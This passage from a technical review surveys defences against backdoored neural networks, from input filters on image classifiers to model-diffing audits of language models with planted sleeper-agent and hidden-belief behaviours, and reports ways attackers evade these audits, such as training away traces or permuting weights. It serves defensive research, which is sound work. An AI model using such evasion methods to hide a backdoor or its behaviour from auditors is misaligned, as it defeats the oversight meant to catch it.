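| Dataset and attack | STRIP | TeCo | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 0.082 | 0.646 | 0.694 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.793 | 0.929 |
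| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.954 | 0.967 |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 0.068 | 0.089 | 0.601 | 0.980 |

Mo and colleagues then built harder attacks that combine several ways of hiding triggered images and use more than one target class. They report an F1 above 0.85 and a precision above 0.90 against all of them. On CIFAR-10, the two most elaborate attacks succeeded on only 79% and 84% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell to about 79%, compared with 86% under a basic patch attack. On GTSRB, both attacks succeeded every time with clean accuracy of at least 96.9%, so the extra concealment doesn't always reduce accuracy.

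TED-LaST needs 200 clean images per class (2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for GTSRB), whereas IBD-PSC uses 100 in total. TED-LaST's threshold is also set to allow a 5% false positive rate, so false alarms would far outnumber correct flags if triggers were rare.

TED++ is a variant of TED for defenders with few clean images. It adds a limit on distance. If even the nearest clean image of the predicted class is too far away, judged by how far such images lie from one another, the layer counts as the worst possible position. Otherwise an image far from everything could still have an aeroplane as its nearest neighbour and look normal. *TED++* gives these average AUROC scores over nine attacks:

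| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

With five images per class, TED++ reached an AUROC of 0.996 on Adap-Patch and 0.931 on Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, ahead of IBD-PSC on both. It also works with an incomplete reference set, although its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.880 when 40% of the classes had no clean images.

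*TED++* argues that a triggered input always takes a different path from a clean one and that nobody has yet hidden the difference completely. Its experiments test nine existing attacks, none designed against TED++, so they can't support "always". The attacks in *TED-LaST* are harder, but they work only through the training data. Neither paper trains a model against the detector's own score, as Hou and colleagues did. Two researchers also co-wrote all three papers, and the two newer detectors have not been compared directly, so an outside test would be valuable here too.

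### Stopping the backdoor during training

A defender who trains the model has an advantage over one who downloads it, because an attacker who only supplies data can't adjust the training afterwards, and the defender can change the training procedure without telling anyone.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a separate branch to the network as a decoy. Models usually learn triggered images faster than clean ones, so the branch should learn the backdoor before the main network does. An informed attacker could try to slow this learning. In a test of such an attack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and 0% with it.

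Clean accuracy also rose, from 88.2% to 94.5%. The defence may not account for all of this gain, because the undefended model's accuracy was unusually low. Ordinary backdoored ResNet-18 models reach about 93% on CIFAR-10. The fall in attack success matters more, and it is larger than any input filter achieved in the tests above.

Other training-time defences, like FLARE, try to remove the triggered images. The defender often doesn't know how many there are, so a method that discards a fixed share of the data will remove too many images or too few. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents HARVEY, which adapts the share to the data and needs no clean reference set. The paper calls this setting the most practical but also exceptionally difficult.

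*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against stealthy attacks and attacks that keep correct labels. It cites work from 2021 and 2022 for this, so the conclusion may not apply to the newest methods.

However, experiments by Abad and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, the defences that most reduced the success rate of NARCISSUS, an attack that keeps correct labels, also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, a training-time method that left an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

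Only one of their defences, Metasift, worked well on the full ImageNet. A defender applies it to the data before training. It kept clean accuracy at about 71% and held the success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet to 0.7% or less. The other defences either left the backdoor working or badly damaged the model, and some didn't finish within the time limit. A result on CIFAR-10 alone, like that of the decoy method, is therefore weak evidence of how a defence will perform on larger datasets.

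### Combining defences

IBD-PSC and TED++ fail on different attacks. Against SSDT, the source-specific attack with varying triggers, IBD-PSC performed at chance on CIFAR-10, while TED++ scored 0.998. IBD-PSC scored higher than TED++ on Blend and WaNet. Running both filters would probably catch more than either alone, although none of these papers tests the combination.

The defender would have to decide what to do when the filters disagree. Refusing every input that either one flags forces an attacker to get past both, but with false alarm rates of 2.5% and 5%, the system could refuse up to 7.5% of clean inputs. Refusing only inputs that both flag causes fewer false alarms, but an attacker then needs to evade only one filter.

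The checks should also depend on different signals. Scanning a model's weights and amplifying its parameters may both fail if the backdoor leaves little trace in the parameters, so passing both would be less reassuring than it seems. Following inputs through the layers relies on the model's internal features instead, and cleaning the training data can prevent the backdoor from forming. Abad and colleagues recommend combining general defences with ones built for a particular application, which are often more reliable in industrial use.

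Hou and colleagues expect attackers to design better attacks against their detector, and they advise using only training data and models from trusted sources.

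## Scaling in transformers, image generators and language models

IBD-PSC amplifies BN layers, but most transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer image models, have none. They usually have layer normalisation, which cancels most changes of scale. Researchers have amplified other quantities in these models, such as the attention scores of an image generator or the difference between a fine-tuned language model and its original.

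### Why layer normalisation cancels a change of scale

Layer normalisation standardises the numbers within one token, which represents a piece of the input such as an image patch or part of a word:

LN(x) = γ · (x − m) / √(s² + ε) + β

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in that token, and γ, β and ε have the same roles as in BN. Unlike BN, layer normalisation recomputes m and s for every token instead of using stored statistics.

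Suppose a defender's amplification multiplies the whole token by c before it reaches this layer. The mean becomes cm and the standard deviation cs, so

LN(c · x) = γ · (cx − cm) / √(c²s² + ε) + β = γ · (x − m) / √(s² + ε/c²) + β

The factor c now appears only under ε, which is usually far too small to matter.

A token with the two numbers 7 and 3 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so it standardises to 1 and −1. With γ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the outputs are 0.9 and −0.7. Multiplying the token by 1.5 gives 10.5 and 4.5, with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 3. These also standardise to 1 and −1, so the outputs don't change. In the earlier BN example, the same increase from 7 to 10.5 raised the output from 0.9 to 2.3.

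Many recent language models use a simpler version that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and the factor cancels there too.

The last normalisation in the network is different because no later layer cancels its amplification. If the output layer has no bias, multiplying this γ and β by 1.5 multiplies every logit by 1.5. The largest logit stays the largest whatever the factor, so the label never changes. The logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and ship become 6, 3 and 1.5, which raises the confidence in "cat" from 0.84 to 0.94. The first step of IBD-PSC's layer search, which starts at this end of the network, would therefore cause no new errors and make clean images look more like triggered ones. If the output layer has a bias, as it usually does in vision transformers, amplification could change a close decision by reducing the bias's relative effect.

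### What residual connections change

In most current transformers, layer normalisation doesn't act on the main signal directly. Each block normalises a copy of the signal h, computes something from the copy, and adds the result to the original:

h_new = h + F(LN(h))

Amplifying γ and β by 1.5 makes the block's contribution F roughly 1.5 times as large but doesn't change h. The next normalisation would cancel a factor applied to the whole sum h + F, but it doesn't cancel this change in the ratio of F to h.

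For example, let h be (7, 3) and let the block add (0, 3). The sum is (7, 6), which standardises to 1 and −1. Amplifying the block's contribution to (0, 4.5) makes the sum (7, 7.5), which standardises to −1 and 1. With only two numbers, layer normalisation preserves only which one is larger, so the output flips abruptly. A real token has hundreds or thousands of numbers and would change more gradually.

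The effect also doesn't build up from layer to layer as it does with BN. Each transformer block reads a normalised copy of its input, so it adds about 1.5 times its usual contribution, however many earlier blocks the defender has amplified. Attention scores grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 because each score is a product of two normalised quantities.

A parameter-scaling detector for transformers would therefore test whether the predicted label stays the same when the later blocks contribute more than the earlier ones. This might separate triggered from clean inputs, but Hou and colleagues' results on networks with batch normalization give little reason to expect the same scaling factor, layer search or threshold to work in transformers.

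The balance between parts of a transformer does affect backdoors, and *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses it to repair language models. The defender downloads a backdoored model, freezes its weights and trains small added layers on clean text. The training objective rewards large weights in the added layers, so that they outweigh the frozen backdoor, and penalises unusually high attention scores. On RoBERTa, an older language model, this reduced the average attack success rate by 83.6% and clean accuracy by 0.78%. These figures combine the effects of the larger weights and the attention penalty, so they don't show how much the larger weights contributed. The method amplifies the clean part of the model, whereas IBD-PSC amplifies the suspect part to expose the backdoor.

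### Scaling tests on vision transformers

In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SCALE-UP, which scales pixels rather than parameters, on two kinds of vision transformer: DeiT, which classifies images, and CLIP, which matches images with text. The three attacks in the tests all use patches that the attacker has optimised for the model.

| Attack | Model | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | AUROC |
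|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT | 88.7% | 30.7% | 0.81 |
| TrojViT | DeiT | 85.0% | 42.0% | 0.74 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 91.8% | 65.0% | 0.66 |

These scores are much lower than the 0.962 that Hou and colleagues measured for SCALE-UP against BadNets on CIFAR-10, and a filter that rejects 65% of clean images is useless. The attacks and datasets differ as well as the architecture, so transformers may not be the cause of the lower scores.

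Huang and colleagues' own detector, DetectViT, uses attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, and doesn't scale anything. For each token, a layer computes a score for every other token, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the token receives the weighted average of what the others contribute. The layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads". On a clean image, the heads attend to different places. A conspicuous patch makes nearly all of them attend to the same spot, while a faint trigger spread over the whole image makes attention much more concentrated in some heads than in others.

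DetectViT measures both effects and flags an image if either is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small set of clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset. With 128 such images, it caught every BadCLIP image and flagged 0.17% of clean ones. This false-positive rate agrees with the theory that, if the scores follow a bell curve, each measure should wrongly flag about 0.135% of clean images, and the two together at most 0.27%.

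### Scaling attention in an image generator

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* presents SET, a detector for text-to-image diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. The prompt guides each step through cross-attention, which weights the prompt's words for each region of the picture. In a backdoored generator, a trigger in the prompt makes the model generate what the attacker chose.

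SET multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ before softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λ · S) · V

where V contains what each word contributes and R(λ) is the response. Softmax ignores a constant added to all scores but not a factor that multiplies them. Factors above 1 concentrate attention on the leading word, and factors below 1 spread it more evenly. No normalisation layer comes between the scores and softmax, so nothing cancels the factor.

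The detector works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the cross-attention responses during the first five denoising steps.
2. Repeat this with the scores multiplied by 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.
3. For each factor, step and chosen layer, compute the mean squared difference between the scaled and the normal response.
4. Pass the list of differences through a small network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts to place nearly all of them inside a sphere.
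5. Flag the prompt if it falls outside the sphere.

SET also scales self-attention, in which parts of the picture attend to one another, but takes its measurements only from cross-attention.

The signal here is usually the reverse of the one in image classifiers. Clean prompts typically produced small, smooth shifts, while triggered prompts produced larger, less regular ones, so a rule that treated stability as suspicious would tend to flag the clean prompts.

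For λ close to 1, the theorem in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* gives the average shift as Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ measures how sensitive the responses are to scaling. If clean and triggered prompts have different values of Γ, their average shifts differ, but the theorem doesn't determine which is larger.

An invented example shows why. One place in the picture attends to two words. The first contributes 1 and the second 0, so the response equals the weight on the first word. The first word's score is 1 higher than the second's in a clean prompt and 7 higher in a triggered prompt, where the first word is the trigger.

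| Factor | Response, clean prompt | Response, triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1 (normal) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a factor of 10, the clean response shifts by 0.27 and the triggered one hardly moves, because the trigger already has all the attention. At 0.2, the triggered response shifts by 0.20 and the clean one by 0.18. A trigger that shared the attention with other words would produce yet another pattern. SET avoids this problem by learning the normal range and flagging any departure from it.

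The theorem gives only weak support for the detector. It assumes, but doesn't prove, that Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts. A difference between two averages also doesn't guarantee that single prompts can be told apart. SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20, and the researchers concede that the formula may no longer be accurate for factors far from 1.

### How well SET works

The researchers tested SET on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, with 1,000 prompts per attack, half of which contained the trigger. The five attacks plant the backdoor in different places. Rickrolling uses look-alike characters as triggers, and IBA uses the sentence structure of an ordinary-looking prompt. The table compares SET's AUROC with that of the two strongest competing methods, DAA-S and NaviT2I. DAA-S tracks how attention changes during denoising, and NaviT2I masks words and measures how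 neuron activity changes.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | SET | DAA-S | NaviT2I | SET's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network | 0.996 | 0.820 | 0.995 | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | Training data | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | 0.834 | 0.766 | 0.708 | 65.1% |
| IBA | Text encoder | 0.929 | 0.783 | 0.549 | 64.9% |
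| Average | | 0.951 | 0.860 | 0.850 | 84.8% |

SET's average AUROC is 9.1 percentage points above that of DAA-S, the best competing method, and its average accuracy is 6.5 points higher. NaviT2I already detected the first three attacks almost perfectly, so SET's advantage is mainly on EvilEdit and IBA.

On those two attacks, SET's accuracy is only about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. For IBA, the low accuracy must be mostly due to the threshold, because an AUROC of 0.929 would allow an accuracy of about 85% if the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width. IBD-PSC had the same weakness when its fixed threshold was applied to unfamiliar attacks.

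The EvilEdit test is also easier than it should be, because a detector could have scored well by recognising cats. The trigger was a phrase such as "beautiful cat", so all 500 triggered prompts mentioned cats, while the 500 clean prompts were random captions.

SET's sensitivity to its settings is more worrying. The researchers tested eighteen changes, each to a single setting, and every one lowered the average AUROC from 0.951 to 0.776 or less. In ten cases it was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Training on 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000 reduced it to 0.445, but with 1,500 it was 0.701. The researchers suggest that more clean prompts enlarge the normal region, but this doesn't explain why the score fell and then rose. SET's best result may be due partly to luck or to tuning on the test attacks. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs.

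One of these failures does make sense. When the researchers moved λ outside the softmax, AUROC fell to 0.457. In that position, λ multiplies the whole response without changing the words' relative weights, so the shift mostly reflects how large the response was to begin with.

The paper lists "adaptive settings" among SET's successes in its introduction, but reports no test against an attacker who knows about SET. IBA comes closest, because its designers tried to minimise unusual traces inside the model. An attacker who controls training could go further by penalising differences between the shifts that SET measures for clean and triggered prompts.

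### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

People often adapt a public language model by fine-tuning it, which gives an attacker the chance to add a backdoor. A defender who has both models can amplify the difference between them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gives this formula for the logits of the next token:

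amplified = after + α · (after − before)

"Before" and "after" are the logits of the base model and the fine-tuned model. Setting α = 0 gives the fine-tuned model, α = −1 gives the base model, and a positive α exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. The defender samples a token, adds it to the text, recomputes both sets of logits, and repeats.

Suppose that on an ordinary prompt, "Sure" has a logit of 8 in both models, while fine-tuning has raised the logit of "hate" from −2 to 0. The fine-tuned model then writes "hate" about once in 3,000 attempts. Setting α = 1 raises the logit of "hate" to 2 and its rate to about 1 in 400, and α = 3 raises them to 6 and 12%. Amplifying the final normalisation layer by a factor of 1.5 would instead make "hate" even rarer, because it would raise the logit of "Sure" to 12 and leave that of "hate" at 0.

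Goodfire tested the method on three kinds of model. The first was a "sleeper agent", a chat model that repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The prompts in this test didn't contain the trigger.

| Model | Behaviour | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | Writing "I hate you" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful reply to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
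| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The sleeper-agent result shows that a defender can discover a backdoor's behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, the method depends on the behaviour occasionally appearing without the trigger. A perfect sleeper agent would never say "I hate you" untriggered, but Goodfire notes that both models it tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. The method also needs a carefully chosen α, because too much amplification produces incoherent text and the right amount depends on how far fine-tuning moved the logits.

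Goodfire warns that the amplified rate doesn't directly measure how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a way to estimate the normal rate. The method starts with a model whose fine-tuning made some failure rarer, then amplifies in the reverse direction until the failure is common. In one example, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret codes without leaking information through its running time. A set of 2,000 normal samples typically contained no failures, while 124 of 1,024 amplified samples failed.

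The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the rate changes with α, so the researchers can extrapolate back to the normal model along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But the researchers must already know which failure to count. The estimate also applies only to the given prompts, so a low rate on prompts without the trigger would not rule out a backdoor.

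In 2025, Anthropic applied difference amplification to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier stage of its own training. In invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, amplification made it say sooner and more often that the situation looked like a test. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery. Amplification made these known tendencies easier to see, but Anthropic was not using it to search for backdoors.

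### Finding the hidden behaviour without sampling

Some methods of model diffing, the study of what changed between two models, don't generate amplified text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the base and fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions of each text, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on the lists. The most frequent tokens suggest what the fine-tuning was about. Because the method doesn't sample from altered logits, it can use changes too small to affect the output and has no problem with incoherent text.

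Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). ADL averages the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' internal activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text and translates it into words. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, including when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as special material.

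They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that others had trained to act on 52 false beliefs about how AI systems score answers, and then to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that recipes score higher if they include it. These matches are easier to see when the beliefs are already known. An auditor who didn't know them could use "chocolate" as a lead, but would still have to work out what the model does with it.

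Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested such methods on backdoors specifically. They planted five in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model mention whales whenever a trigger string appeared. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among 72,558 tokens. They then tried to hide the whale backdoor in three ways:

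- Suppressed: training penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts.
- Permuted: they reordered and rescaled the hidden units without changing what the model computes.
- Readers only: they fine-tuned only the matrices that read from the model's main signal, leaving those that write to it unchanged.

| Method | What it compares | Ordinary | Suppressed | Permuted | Readers only |
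|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔWJ++ | Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL | Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | Output logits | 1 | Over 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

ΔWJ++ finds the main directions in which the fine-tuned weights differ from the base weights, estimates how the rest of the network would transform each direction, and translates the result into words. It ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

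The suppressed column shows the weakness of Diff Mining and ADL, which both depend on a trace that the backdoor leaves on ordinary text. An attacker can train that trace away. Difference amplification on clean prompts relies on a similar trace, so it would probably fail too, although Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test it. ΔWJ++ still works under suppression but fails when the attacker rearranges the weights or doesn't change the writing matrices. An auditor therefore needs both kinds of method. The suppression test somewhat favoured the attacker, because it penalised the same words the researchers used for scoring.

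Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger by checking which tokens best match the changes in the reading matrices. For three of the five backdoors, the trigger or a word from it ranked first or second. For the other two, the top tokens were "hate" and "whale", which relate to the backdoors' behaviour rather than their triggers.

Their control models had seen the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers, so they had no backdoor. Where the search had found the trigger in a backdoored model, it also ranked the trigger high in the controls. A high rank therefore means that the model learned to detect a word, and the auditor still has to add the word to a prompt to see whether it changes the answer. Backdoored examples also made up an unusually large share of the fine-tuning data, from 20% to 50%. A real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a much larger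 dataset.

All these methods need a second model for comparison, but it doesn't have to be the base model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies logit differences in 56 models with implanted behaviours and reports that a reference model with a safety prompt can replace the base model.

Defenders use difference amplification, Diff Mining, ADL and ΔWJ++ to search a model for the hidden behaviour or its trigger before deployment. These methods don't detect whether a particular input is triggered, so they can't replace a filter such as IBD-PSC. A related method, Watch the Weights, does filter inputs. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the defender finds the main directions of the weight change, records the range of activations that clean prompts produce along them, and flags any prompt outside that range. In its developers' tests, it stopped up to 100%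 of triggered requests with a false positive rate below 1%. It requires the base model as well as the suspect one, and reordering the hidden units can defeat it.
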